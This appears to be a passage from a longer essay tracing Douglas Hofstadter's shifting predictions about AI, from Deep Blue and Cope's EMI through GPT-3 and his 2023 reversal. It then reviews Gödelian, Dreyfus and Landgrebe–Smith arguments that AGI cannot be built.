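Near the end of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter listed ten questions about AI and speculated about the answer to each. One was whether there would be chess programs that could beat anyone. He answered no. Programs might beat anyone at chess, but they would not be only chess players: "They will be programs of general intelligence." He imagined one declining a game because it was bored with chess and would rather discuss poetry.

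In the mid-1970s, the best chess programs played like good amateurs, using brute force to examine huge numbers of possible continuations. Experiments showed that strong human players instead recognize a position at a glance as one of a familiar kind that calls for a particular strategy. Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and chess champion, argued that without this ability no program would ever match the best players. Hofstadter agreed, and also assumed that a program with this ability would be generally intelligent.

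Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov in 1997 refuted the prediction. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second and could only play chess, so Hearst was wrong that brute force would never be enough. The second assumption failed twenty years later, when DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and used a neural network to judge positions, much as Hearst's experts did. AlphaZero examined only about 80,000 positions a second and played far better than any person, but like Deep Blue, it could not discuss poetry.

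Hofstadter told Google engineers at a 2014 meeting that he had been "dead wrong" about chess, as Mitchell recounts in her 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*. He had been calmer in an earlier essay on computer music, "Staring Emmy Straight in the Eye—and Doing My Best Not to Flinch", which compared Deep Blue's victory to the day when computers overtook people at calculating the digits of π. Each event, he wrote, had shown that an activity was "more mechanical than we had realized", and he still thought human intelligence was profound and mysterious.

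That is a fair lesson about chess. But Hofstadter believed AI was remote because of his intuitions about which abilities require a full mind, and those intuitions had just proved wrong in the clearest test case.

Some of his other speculations held up better. He suggested that a thinking computer might be bad at arithmetic because its idea of a number, like ours, would exist many levels above the circuits doing the calculating. Early chatbots did get long multiplications wrong, while running on chips that performed trillions of multiplications a second. His claim that nobody could make an intelligent program more interested in baseball by adjusting a few of its parameters held up less well. In 2024 Anthropic made a version of its Claude model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge by strengthening a single pattern of activity inside it. He wrote that he didn't know whether machines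 would become superintelligent, and that the idea might not even make sense.

### A computer program that imitated Chopin

Hofstadter cared much more about music than about chess. In the same list, he had predicted that a program would write beautiful music one day, but not soon, because it would first need emotions as complex as ours. It would have to make its own way through the world and feel what that was like. He later told Mitchell, "I would have staked my life on it."

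He had to reconsider in the mid-1990s, when he came across a program by David Cope, a composer at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Cope called it Experiments in Musical Intelligence, or EMI, and Hofstadter called it Emmy. EMI imitated a composer by cutting that composer's works into short fragments and putting fragments from different works together in a new order. It chose each fragment to follow smoothly from the one before in melody and texture. It also looked for short patterns that recurred across several of the composer's pieces and kept them intact, because they made the style recognizable. It labeled passages by how they built up or released tension, and tried to give the new piece a similar overall shape.

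Hofstadter played one of EMI's mazurkas on his own piano. He told Mitchell that it didn't sound exactly like Chopin, but that it sounded enough like Chopin, and enough like coherent music, to trouble him deeply.

He then tried the program on experts. During a lecture at the Eastman School of Music in Rochester, New York, a pianist performed two mazurkas for an audience that included several professors of composition and music theory. The first was a little-known piece by Chopin and the second was by EMI. A listener later wrote that the first had grace and charm but lacked Chopin's powers of invention, and that the second was "clearly the genuine Chopin". Many of the faculty voted the same way.

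The listening test was a weak experiment, because a listener who guesses between two pieces is wrong half the time. Cope also chose which of EMI's many compositions to make public, while Chopin was represented by a mazurka obscure enough that experts wouldn't recognize it. The test does show that trained listeners could not reliably tell EMI's music from Chopin's in a short piece, which was already more than Hofstadter had thought possible. But EMI needed Chopin's works before it could write in his style, so the test doesn't show that it could do what Chopin did.

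Hofstadter took only a little comfort from that dependence. In the essay he considered three explanations for EMI's success: Chopin, music or the human mind was shallower than he had believed. He disliked all three. He had long accepted that people are machines of a kind, but he was frightened that a machine thousands or millions of times simpler than a brain might produce something that moved him. Mitchell writes that when he described this fear to the Google engineers in 2014, they were mystified, because they took it for granted that machines would get smarter and saw nothing terrifying in that.

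Hofstadter's view that AI was remote was always partly a wish. He told Cohen and Nir-Buchbinder that he would have been "extremely upset" if AI had come close to human intelligence within thirty years, because it would have made him fear that "our minds and souls were not deep".

### The Stanford symposium of 2000

In 1999 Kurzweil and Moravec each published a book predicting that machines would overtake people during the coming century. Hofstadter responded by organizing two public discussions, one at Indiana University that year and a larger one at Stanford on April 1, 2000, under the title "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" Foresight Institute's *Controversial Spiritual Robots Debate Now Online* reports that he asked the panel whether computers would really become "not only deeply creative but deeply emotive", and whether this was "Reasonable fact or complete fiction?" In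 the announcement, which Eugene Leitl forwarded to a mailing list, Hofstadter also asked whether personalities would blur together once they no longer needed biological bodies.

Between 700 and 800 people came to the symposium, according to Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000). Hofstadter told them that he had stacked the panel. He had left out anyone who thought intelligence requires a biological brain, so that the speakers would spend the afternoon discussing what might happen rather than whether machines can think. Slashdot's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines* notes that nobody on the panel doubted that intelligent machines were possible, but their agreement is no evidence for this because of how Hofstadter had chosen them.

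Kurzweil traced the exponential growth of computing power from mechanical calculators through vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. He claimed that by 2050 a $1,000 computer would match all human brains on earth combined, according to the psychologist Craig Kaplan's notes in Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls ... more* (2000).

Moravec expected to get there through robots. A computer running at 1,000 MIPS could do about as much as the brain of a guppy, he said in the talk transcribed in organism.earth's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*, and this was just enough for a robot to map its surroundings in three dimensions once a second. Before 2010 he expected a vacuum cleaner that would explore a house and map it. Four generations of general-purpose robots would follow over thirty or forty years:

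1. The first, about as capable as a lizard, would run programs for simple chores, perhaps by 2010.
2. The second, comparable to a mouse, would learn from good and bad results.
3. The third would rehearse its actions in a simulation of the world, including the feelings of the people in it.
4. The fourth would be able to reason abstractly and check its plans against the simulation.

Vacuum cleaners that map a house went on sale in about 2010, as he had predicted, but the first generation of general-purpose robots did not follow.

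The most direct challenge to both men came from John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms, which improve programs by mutation and selection. He too thought intelligent machines were possible, but not by 2100. "Progress in software has not followed Moore's law," he said, according to Slashdot. He added that predictions thirty years ahead had always failed unless they had a strong theory behind them, and that nobody had one for intelligence. Kurzweil had claimed that software was also improving exponentially, but when Holland asked him why he thought so, he mentioned only better tools for programmers.

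Holland's example was Go, which has so many more possible positions than chess that faster computers would make little difference. He was right about that, since the main advance behind the 2016 victory of DeepMind's AlphaGo over the champion Lee Sedol was a neural network that had learned to judge positions. But the new idea came 16 years after the symposium, not a century, and no strong theory of intelligence came before it. Researchers could explain only part of why the method worked.

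John Koza, who used evolution to design programs, estimated that the brain has 10¹² connections, each performing about a thousand operations a second. He called the resulting 10¹⁵ operations a brain-second. Ceptual Institute reports that his evolved programs began to rival human designs once he could use one to three brain-seconds of computing on a problem, and he concluded that evolving a whole mind would take enormously more.

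A twenty-year-old has lived for about 630 million seconds, or about 6 × 10²³ operations on Koza's figures. A desktop computer of 2000, running at a billion operations a second, would have needed about 20 million years to perform that many. Yet OpenAI used roughly half that number to train GPT-3 in 2020. Kurzweil also replied to Koza that once one machine has learned something, anyone can copy the result, so the learning has to be done only once. Both points hold up well, although evolving a mind could take far more computation than one lifetime of experience.

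Other speakers were less interested in dates. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine, who later worked through the question word by word on his blog, The Technium, answered "no way". He expected many kinds of machine intelligence, each suited to its own niche as a calculator is to arithmetic, and none that would replace people altogether. Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, believed the optimists' forecasts, so he wanted people to give up the most dangerous research.

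Hofstadter said little about dates that day. He mentioned Cope's program as a sign of how far AI had come, and asked "Who will be 'we' in '93?", meaning 2093, 2493 or any later year ending in 93. The question was whether machines that replaced people but carried on human culture would count as our descendants or as the end of us. Hofstadter told an audience member afterward that he had heard nothing new.

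### The 2005 essay and the 2006 summit

Hofstadter set out his doubts about the singularity in "Moore's Law, Artificial Evolution, and the Fate of Humanity", an essay in *Perspectives on Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2005), a book on John Holland's field of research. In May 2006, Hofstadter spoke directly after Ray Kurzweil at the first Singularity Summit, held at Stanford.

A blogger who attended wrote in *Is the singularity near?* that Hofstadter's best point was that the subject needed much more rigorous discussion. The blogger agreed and found little science in Kurzweil's ideas, but added that Kurzweil might still be the most rigorous speaker there apart from Sebastian Thrun, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory. Thrun had hardly mentioned the singularity and had instead described his team's self-driving car, which had just won a race across the desert.

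Hofstadter also objected that technological progress could follow an S-curve and level off, according to Documenting the Coming Singularity's *A Different Take on Futurism* (2010). Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns already allowed for this, since it holds that a new technology takes over when an old one reaches its limits. The progression from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits supports Kurzweil on hardware, but it gives no reason to think that understanding of the mind, the part of the forecast Hofstadter knew most about, advances in the same way.

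### What he said about dates

Hofstadter gave very few dates, and people who quote him tend to drop the qualifications. His clearest statement is in the interview with Cohen and Nir-Buchbinder, which took place in September 2007 and appeared in English in June 2008. When they asked about Kurzweil's plan to copy human minds onto computers, Hofstadter doubted that this would happen for a very long time. "Centuries, at least," he said, and then, "But I don't know." He added that he was no futurologist.

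The "centuries" therefore refer to a world of uploaded minds living in software. When asked in the same interview whether intelligent machines would ever exist, Hofstadter supposed that they eventually would, but said only that there was still a very long way to go. He came closest to giving a date for human-level AI when he told Mitchell that until recently he had thought it had no chance of arriving in his lifetime, or even his children's.

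Hofstadter did not call the singularity false, and he was much less certain than his reputation as a firm skeptic suggests. In 2007 he complained to *American Scientist* that the mixture of ideas in Kurzweil's and Moravec's books was "very confusing", but he did not reject it outright. He told Mitchell that he had been very skeptical of their scenarios, but that they might be wrong only about the timing, in which case people would be "completely caught off guard".

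Hofstadter wanted Kurzweil and Moravec to justify the goal as well as the forecast. He complained to *American Scientist* that nobody asked "Is this good?" and that speakers at his symposia "didn't confront their own ideas". A reader of the 2010 post replied that the question has no answer, since nobody could have said 150 years ago whether cars would be good, and that Kurzweil at least explained how the technology might improve billions of lives. Hofstadter's complaint was also unfair to Joy, who had spent most of the 2000 symposium arguing that some of this research was too dangerous to continue.

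Hofstadter also attacked Kurzweil's motives. He thought Kurzweil was terrified of death and that "desperate hopes" had clouded his objectivity. That may be true of Kurzweil, who wanted the singularity to come soon, but the same objection applies to Hofstadter, who said in the same interview how much he would hate to see machines match human depth. Their dispute therefore has to be judged on their arguments.

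Hofstadter had no argument that uploading a mind was impossible. As he described Kurzweil's plan, trillions of tiny robots would travel through the brain's blood vessels and record its wiring, and a computer would then run the result. He observed that this "totally bypasses the need for cognitive science or AI". But if the self is a pattern, as he believed, an accurate enough copy would be a self, even if its makers understood little about strange loops or analogy. He objected that a mind alone in a computer would go crazy without a world and other people, but he knew that Kurzweil planned to supply both. He was left with a guess that the technology was centuries away, and disgust at the whole idea.

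### Does complex thought need a complex machine?

Hofstadter's main argument can be put in three steps:

1. Human thought depends on an enormously complex system of fluid concepts.
2. A machine can match the results of human thought only if it is about as complex.
3. Nobody is close to building such a machine, so human-level AI is far off.

Hofstadter came closest to stating the second step in his essay on EMI, where he wrote that he did not expect full human intelligence from "something far simpler, architecturally speaking, than a human brain". The first step doesn't establish the second. Birds fly with muscles, feathers and constant adjustments of the wing, but an aircraft can fly with a fixed wing and a propeller. Hofstadter also needed a reason to think that no simpler method would work. He named two cases in advance, chess and music. Deep Blue was a clear counterexample in chess, and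 EMI was at least a partial one in music.

A defender can reply that both tasks are narrow. A programmer can find one shortcut for chess and another for imitating mazurkas, but a system that may be asked about anything can't have a separate shortcut for every question. Once the range of tasks is wide enough, the simplest system that does them all well might need real general concepts. This argument is much better than the one about chess, and neither Deep Blue nor EMI counts against it. It also makes open-ended conversation the test to watch, because shortcuts should fail there first.

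But even if a machine has to be as complex as a brain, people don't necessarily have to design all that complexity. Erdil estimates that the genome holds only a tiny fraction of the information in the brain's connections, so experience has to supply most of the rest. EMI worked in a similar way on a small scale, since Cope wrote the rules for recombining music and Chopin's scores provided nearly everything that sounded like Chopin. If a fairly simple program can take in complexity from data, the third step fails, and how far people are from understanding the mind is a poor guide to how soon they could build one.

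The argument also depends on what counts as AGI. If AGI must think as people do, with a self and fluid concepts, the second step is nearly true by definition, and Copycat's limitations show how little anyone understood about how to build such a system. If AGI only has to produce the same work as people, the second step is a factual claim, which Hofstadter supported only with his own sense of how deep the mind is.

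Complexity is not a basis for predicting a date. Moravec and Kurzweil published their calculations, so critics can find the doubtful step, as Holland did when he asked about software. Hofstadter didn't calculate his estimate of "centuries", so when machines began to surprise him, he had no step to correct and couldn't tell whether he was wrong by a decade or several hundred years.

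## Why Hofstadter changed his mind

By 2018 Hofstadter had accepted, unhappily in the case of music, that machines could do well at chess and at some kinds of music. Language was closer to his own work. He had spent a year translating Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* into English verse, and he thought that nobody could translate well without understanding.

### Google Translate and the matching towels

In *The Shallowness of Google Translate*, an essay for The Atlantic, Hofstadter (2018) gave the program short passages that any person would understand at once. One described a home where everything comes in pairs: his car and her car, his towels and her towels, his library and hers. In French, the word for "his" or "her" agrees with the thing owned, not the owner, so "his car" and "her car" are both *sa voiture*. Google Translate wrote *sa voiture et sa voiture*, which loses the contrast that was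 the point of the passage. A translator who had pictured the couple could have kept it by adding *à lui* ("his") and *à elle* ("hers").

The blog post *Douglas Hofstadter on the limitations of machine translation* (2018) attributed the failure to a lack of common sense, a familiar weakness of AI. Hofstadter went further, writing that the program related words only to other words and did not even know that words stand for things. When a friend suggested that a database a million or a billion times larger would solve the problem, he disagreed, because the program lacked ideas and more text would not supply them.

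He also tried Google Translate on a Chinese memoir, and it rendered one phrase as "South study walking". In *South Study Walking*, an excerpt from the same essay, Hofstadter (2018) admits that the phrase baffled him too. He searched the web and learned that it was a Qing-dynasty title for a scholar who helped the emperor draft statements. He thought it a pity that Google Translate couldn't look things up as he had. Chatbots with a web browser now can, so that part of the gap came from lacking a tool rather than lacking a mind. *Don't blame Google Translate* (2018), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, described him as complaining that the program didn't translate as well as he did, which few people could do either.

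Hofstadter still saw no reason in principle why a machine could not one day translate jokes and poems. He believed this was "extremely far away", and added that he at least "fervently" hoped so.

### Nonsense questions for GPT-3

By June 2022 Hofstadter was more impressed. In *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, an article for The Economist, he listed achievements he had neither expected nor wished to see in his lifetime. One was the translation of "complex, highly idiomatic passages in a split second", so he had already dropped much of his 2018 complaint. But he denied that there were any concepts behind the fluent prose of GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model.

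Hofstadter's evidence was GPT-3's answers to absurd questions that he and his colleague David Bender had asked it. Asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, GPT-3 answered October 2016. It gave 18 hours and 33 minutes as the world record for walking across the English Channel, and said that fried eggs usually eat toast and fruit for breakfast. Hofstadter called these answers "cluelessly clueless" because he thought the system had no idea that it had no idea. He believed a conscious machine would have to know itself as well as a person does, and he thought that was at least decades away. He asked readers not to hold him to this, since his forecasting record wasn't impressive.

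Hofstadter was still firmly a doubter that month. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson (2022) recalls an email debate in which Hofstadter, Pinker, Marcus and Ernest Davis were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities.

Critics replied that the test was unfair. An LLM continues whatever text it receives, and a transcript in which someone asks a solemn question usually goes on with a solemn answer. If Hofstadter and Bender asked all their questions in one session, each silly answer also made the next one more likely. The discussion of *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a simple remedy, which is to tell GPT-3 beforehand to answer nonsense with "yo be real". It then gave that reply when someone asked how a poppycock can reveal its inner confabulation, and still dated the telephone correctly to 1876. But it also told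 one reader to "be real" for asking who President Warren Harding's great-grandparents were, a sensible question with an obscure answer. Another reader got better results by changing the settings. (One of the original questions wasn't even nonsense, since an asylum seeker had walked through the Channel Tunnel in about 11 hours.)

One commenter defended Hofstadter by estimating how much the warning helps. Suppose GPT-3 normally assigns a question a one in 10,000 chance of being nonsense, and the warning raises this to one in three. To reach an 80% chance, the odds have to rise to 4 to 1. With the warning, they start at 1 to 2, so the question's wording has to raise them by a factor of 8. Without the warning, it has to raise them by a factor of about 40,000. A superficial clue, such as "Obama" and "prime number" in the same sentence, might be enough with the warning, but without it GPT-3 seems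 to need some grasp of what bridges and countries are.

By that reasoning, the test that matters is the one without a warning, and later models seem to have passed it. Readers of the same post reported that ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022, handled Hofstadter's questions without special instructions. A commenter on *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk* tried some of them on GPT-4, which also got them right. These checks were informal, and the questions had been public for months, so developers could have trained their models on them or on similar ones. Even so, about six months after Hofstadter published his demonstration that there was nothing behind the prose, ChatGPT's answers had undercut it.

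### The interview of June 2023

Hofstadter described his change of mind in a podcast interview released on June 29, 2023. When he first learned about computers, around 1960, a single typing error could ruin a program. AI seemed to him the art of making rigid systems behave fluidly, and he expected that no machine would come anywhere near the human mind for hundreds of years. Before the interview, he had usually mentioned a shorter wait. He had told Mitchell only that human-level AI would not arrive in his lifetime or his children's.

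Hofstadter had always accepted that a machine could think in principle, but he lost his confidence that the mind was too complex for any machine to rival it soon. Machines had succeeded first at chess, then at Go, then at translation, then at giving sensible answers to hard questions, and even at poetry, with less and less time between surprises. He said that the mind might not be as "impenetrably complex" as he had imagined when he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

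When Hofstadter was asked how soon machines would eclipse people, he said that part of him thought five years (mid-2028), part thought twenty (2043), and part had no idea, according to The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023). He also said that the systems of the day still made too many mistakes to count as more intelligent than people.

LLMs also troubled him as a theorist, because he believed that a self grows out of a strange loop. An LLM is a feed-forward network, in which signals pass through the layers only from input to output. He said he would never have thought that deep thinking could come out of such a network, and that the fact that it apparently did "just shows that I'm naive".

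Readers of the transcript thought Hofstadter had conceded too much. An LLM does loop when it writes, since each token it produces becomes part of its next input. The readers disagreed about how much information this loop carries. Choosing one token out of about 50,000 conveys at most 16 bits. But the system also keeps its intermediate results for every earlier token and uses them at each step, and in a large model with a long text these can take up gigabytes. It never revises these results, so the process is more like rereading notes than thinking an idea over.

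Developers have since made far more use of this loop by training models to write out many steps of reasoning before they answer. The success of LLMs is therefore weaker evidence against Hofstadter's theory than he supposed. It does not confirm the theory either, because he thinks a self needs both feedback and a rich symbol for itself.

Hofstadter's greatest fear was that people would become insignificant. He thought AI could conceivably destroy humanity. If it did not, it might become as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches. He might have accepted successors who took over across hundreds of years, but he thought this was happening in a few. He compared AI to fire and said that people might already have set the forest alight. He thought about AI every day and had not felt so depressed for a very long time.

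### Had he feared this all along?

Some readers pointed out that Hofstadter had been saying such things in private since at least 2014, while his published essays stayed dismissive. The evidence is Mitchell's account of his meeting with Google engineers in May of that year, where he told them he was "terrified" and that people were rushing ahead "blindly and deliriously". Mitchell published this account in her 2019 book, four years before the interview.

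The claim is right about his fear but wrong about his forecast. In 2014 he was still very skeptical of Kurzweil's scenarios, though he worried that they might come true anyway. In 2023 he expected something like them. Because he had worried privately for so long, his published essays of 2018 and 2022 are a poor guide to how sure he was, and the word "hopes" in the 2018 essay now looks like a sign of that worry.

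### What he told David Brooks

The New York Times columnist David Brooks, not to be confused with Rodney Brooks, had taken comfort from Hofstadter's essay on Google Translate. When he learned of the interview, he called Hofstadter to ask what had happened. Hofstadter says in Brooks's column of July 13, 2023, *Human Beings Are Soon Going to Be Eclipsed*, that ChatGPT was "jumping through hoops I would never have imagined it could".

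The column contains the closest thing to an argument for his new view. Hofstadter has long held that intelligence is the ability to find the essence of a situation, mostly by analogy. For example, if a columnist says he never wanted you to read his column anyway, you think of sour grapes. Hofstadter said that AI could not do this reliably two years earlier but now did it all the time, so he saw no good reason to deny that it thinks. He also believes that anything that thinks is conscious to some degree, a dog more than a bee and an adult more than an infant. He said people would soon have to grant machines "some degree of consciousness, some degree of aliveness".

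Brooks objected that chatbots depend on human thought, since they recombine what people have written about their own experiences. Even if he is right, that doesn't settle whether chatbots can find the essence of a situation that nobody has written about.

Hofstadter offered no test of this, although his own field had one. In 2023, psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, reported that GPT-3 did better than students on letter puzzles modeled on Copycat's. Martha Lewis and Mitchell then set similar puzzles using scrambled alphabets. People did nearly as well as before, but the GPT models of the time, including GPT-4, did much worse. So when he spoke to Brooks, LLMs could make many analogies of the kind he had studied, but less flexibly than people.

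### GPT-4 writes as Hofstadter

On July 8, between the interview and the column, Hofstadter (2023) published another essay in The Atlantic. Anyone who read only that essay would have thought he hadn't changed his mind. A reader had asked GPT-4 to explain, in Hofstadter's voice, why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. GPT-4's answer began with his fascination, since he was a young student, with the deep links between unrelated fields.

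The true story is odder, and *Hofstadter on LLMs* (2023) quotes part of it. Inspired by Lewis Carroll, Hofstadter had written two dialogues between Achilles and the Tortoise, and on a whim he called the second one "Fugue" because of its unusual structure. It wasn't a fugue, but the title gave him the idea of writing dialogues that did have the form of Bach's counterpoint, which is how Bach got into the book. A system that predicts likely text will tend to miss such an unlikely story.

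The Decoder reports that Hofstadter found GPT-4's version "a travesty from top to bottom". He called such systems "repellent and threatening to humanity", partly because they were flooding the world with fakery. He thought widespread trust in programs that had never had an experience outside text would undermine the idea of truth that society depends on.

Most of this is consistent with the interview. A system can write bad imitations in 2023 and still be improving fast enough to overtake people within twenty years, and he loathed that prospect in both places. The conflict is over whether LLMs think. In the essay, he describes a chatbot as "chatting randomly away at dazzling speed", but in the column five days later he asks how anyone can say that it lacks understanding. Perhaps he was thinking of a poor imitation of himself in the essay and of the best answers he had seen in the column.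 But he published no account of when an LLM is thinking and when it is only chatting, so it is hard to say what he had come to believe about them.

### The letter of 2025

Two years later, Hofstadter sounded more as he had in the essay. In *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, Marcus printed a letter that Hofstadter had sent to someone who believed that LLMs were becoming conscious. Mind Matters' *Computer scientist responds to claims that chatbots are conscious* dates Marcus's post to July 9, 2025. Hofstadter wrote that he had received dozens of similar emails, full of excited talk about recursion and equations such as "Alignment x Love = Awakening". He thought the chatbots' contributions read like rehashed science fiction, and he found nothing in them that resembled "genuine thinking".

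Hofstadter wrote that being an "I" is about having experiences in the physical world, including suffering, joy, curiosity and the fear of death. He blamed the Eliza effect, people's tendency to credit a fluent program with understanding, which is named after a 1960s chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist. In 2018 he had accused admirers of Google Translate of the same tendency.

In the letter, Hofstadter doesn't forecast when machines will overtake people, and he doesn't withdraw his fear that they will. An LLM can write empty prose about its soul and still be very good at mathematics. But the letter is hard to reconcile with what he had told David Brooks about thinking and consciousness. His reversal therefore looks firmer on how soon machines will surpass people than on whether LLMs have minds.

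### What the reversal is worth as evidence

Hofstadter moved toward a conclusion he hated. His earlier doubts had been partly wishful, so he had a strong motive to explain ChatGPT away, and for a while he tried. His change of mind is therefore more persuasive than his earlier confidence or the enthusiasm of someone who had been looking forward to the singularity.

Hofstadter's change of mind also followed failed predictions. He had been wrong about chess, and wrong that more text would not help much with translation. But a failure of this kind can mean either that the machine has a mind or that the task doesn't need one. When Deep Blue won, Hofstadter drew the second conclusion about chess. One of Marcus's readers praised him for this and argued that people should reason the same way about LLMs, since text that a thinker might write does not prove that a thinker wrote it.

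A good reply, which Hofstadter did not spell out, is that chatbots cope with open-ended conversation, where separate shortcuts like the ones for chess and mazurkas should fail first. That was a sound reason to become less sure that human-level AI was centuries away, but it doesn't show that human-level AI is five years away. Hofstadter reached "5 years" and "20 years" by intuition, as he had "hundreds of years", so the new figures deserve no more trust than the old one.

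Another reader thought Hofstadter had overcorrected. Someone who had always regarded neural networks as one part of the answer had less reason to be shocked by GPT-4. That person might still think AGI would need other parts, perhaps including the kind of self-model Hofstadter had long described. Mitchell knew his fears better than almost anyone but did not share them. In July 2023 she argued in *Science* that LLMs may do well on some tests because the answers were in their training data or because they had learned shortcuts.

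Skeptics who had liked to cite Hofstadter could no longer do so after his reversal. After talking to him, David Brooks wrote that he believed in the limits of AI "a lot less fervently than I did last week". This was reasonable if he had doubted early AGI because Hofstadter did. But Hofstadter was reacting to chatbots that anyone could try, so his alarm adds little evidence for someone who has already taken their abilities into account.

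## Arguments that AGI cannot be built

Brooks and Hofstadter both accepted that a machine could in principle have a mind. Other doubters deny this, or think that nobody could build such a machine. If any of them is right, the growth in time horizons must stop short of AGI, however fast it is now.

### Gödel's theorem and the mind

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. In 1931 Gödel proved that if such a system is consistent and includes a moderate amount of arithmetic, it cannot prove every true statement of arithmetic. For any such system *S*, he showed how to construct a sentence *G* that amounts to "*S* cannot prove this sentence". If *S* proved *G*, it could also prove that a proof of *G* exists, which contradicts *G*. A consistent system therefore cannot prove *G*, which is what *G* states, so *G* is true.

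The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas turned this theorem against the idea that the mind is a computer. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, machines and Gödel*, argued roughly as follows:

1. A machine that produces truths of arithmetic works like a formal system, because its starting assumptions and operations are fixed.
2. If the machine is consistent, it cannot produce its own Gödel sentence.
3. A person can see that this sentence is true.
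4. Therefore no machine is a complete model of the human mind.

Adding the missing sentence to the machine's axioms doesn't help, because this creates a new machine with a new Gödel sentence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Lucas claimed to have a recipe for refuting any particular machine that someone proposes as a model of the mind, not a proof that minds are better than machines in general.

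Hofstadter replied in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that people would eventually be unable to follow the recipe. Suppose an engineer gives the machine a rule that adds the whole infinite series of Gödel sentences at once. The result is still a formal system, so it has a Gödel sentence outside the series. Adding that one starts a second infinite series, and so on. To construct the next sentence, a person has to describe the infinite stage that the process has reached, and logicians have proved that no mechanical method can name all these stages. From time to time the person needs a new idea, and Hofstadter thought that anyone would eventually run out. After that, the machine has a Gödel sentence that the person can't construct either, so the third premise fails.

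Lucas answered such objections by saying that he was concerned with what a mind can do in principle, and that other mathematicians, or even computers, could help. But if a mind needs a computer's help to outdo a computer, its success is poor evidence that minds surpass computers.

The third premise has a worse problem. A person can show only that if *S* is consistent, then *G* is true, and *S* can prove this too. To go beyond what *S* can prove, the person must also know that *S* is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent *S* cannot prove its own consistency. A person may have good outside reasons to trust a simple system, but if *S* describes the person's own mind, they can't check it from outside. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection to Lucas before the paper came out.

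Lucas replied that people's inconsistencies are mistakes, which they correct when they notice them, whereas a truly inconsistent machine would assert anything. But a contradiction can go unnoticed for years. Gottlob Frege, an exceptionally careful logician, built his life's work on axioms he believed to be true, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that they led to a contradiction.

The argument also applies only to machines that make no errors. Turing pointed this out in 1948 and added that "this is not a requirement for intelligence" (quoted in *Beyond Turing Machines*, 2009). In Hofstadter's thinking computer that is bad at arithmetic, the circuits could follow their rules perfectly while the program running on them believed something false. The arithmetic statements that an error-prone chatbot asserts don't form a consistent system, so Gödel's theorem doesn't identify any truth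 that it can't assert.

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes a summary of his version. Suppose a formal system *F* captures all of a mathematician's reasoning. She knows her reasoning is sound, so *F* is sound, and so is the larger system made of *F* and the statement that she is *F*. She can therefore see that the larger system's Gödel sentence is true, although that system can't prove it. Penrose concluded that no computation captures her reasoning, that consciousness depends on quantum processes, and that explaining it may take a revolution in physics.

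Penrose's argument requires a mathematician to know that her own reasoning is sound, and Frege's case shows how easily she could be wrong. Krajewski (2020) argues in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem* that Gödel's theorems alone do not imply that the mind is not mechanical, and that Gödel agreed. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded only that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical problems that people can never solve.

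### Dreyfus on skill and rules

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who taught at MIT and later at Berkeley, thought AI researchers had misunderstood what experts know. He first attacked the field in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, and at length in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. He argued that a computer can only apply explicit rules to explicit facts, that nobody can write skilled know-how down as rules, and that computers therefore cannot have human skills.

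Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart used learning to drive as one of their examples. An instructor tells a beginner to change into second gear at ten miles an hour. This is bad advice on a steep hill or with a heavy load, so the instructor adds exceptions. Those exceptions have exceptions, and the learner needs another rule to decide which one applies. Experienced drivers notice that the engine is straining and change gear while talking to a passenger, without carrying a longer list of rules in their heads.

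Dreyfus was largely right about the programs of his day. Starting in 1984, the Cyc project employed people to write out common sense as facts and rules, but after decades of work and millions of entries, the system still had nothing like a child's understanding. Dreyfus had also mocked how badly computers played chess, and in 1967 a program beat him.

Neural networks are a counterexample to the first premise of Dreyfus's argument as he originally stated it, even if he was right that nobody can write down how to drive. A computer running a neural network still follows its program exactly, but none of the program's rules is about gears or hills, and nobody has to put what the network learns about driving into words.

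By the early 1990s Dreyfus accepted that networks could do without such rules, but he doubted that they would generalize as people do. He and his brother told a story, which may never have happened, about a network the army trained to spot tanks hidden among trees. It did very well, but then someone realized the photographs with tanks had been taken on a different day from those without, and the network had learned to recognize the weather. Any set of examples fits many patterns, and Dreyfus thought a network would pick the ones people pick only if it shared their needs and purposes, and perhaps their bodies.

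Experiments can test this prediction, and the results so far are mixed. LLMs usually understand what a question is about, even though they have no needs or bodies. But the GPT models that did badly on Lewis and Mitchell's scrambled alphabets had not learned the pattern that people see. Dreyfus's later objection therefore describes a real weakness, but it doesn't show that more varied training could never remove it.

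### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, a mathematician, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, claim that AGI is mathematically impossible. The University at Buffalo, where Smith teaches, summarized their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* in two claims: human intelligence is a capability of a complex system, and nobody can model such a system well enough to run it on a computer. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, points out that their argument also needs a third claim, that emulating the human brain and nervous system in software is the only way to build AGI.

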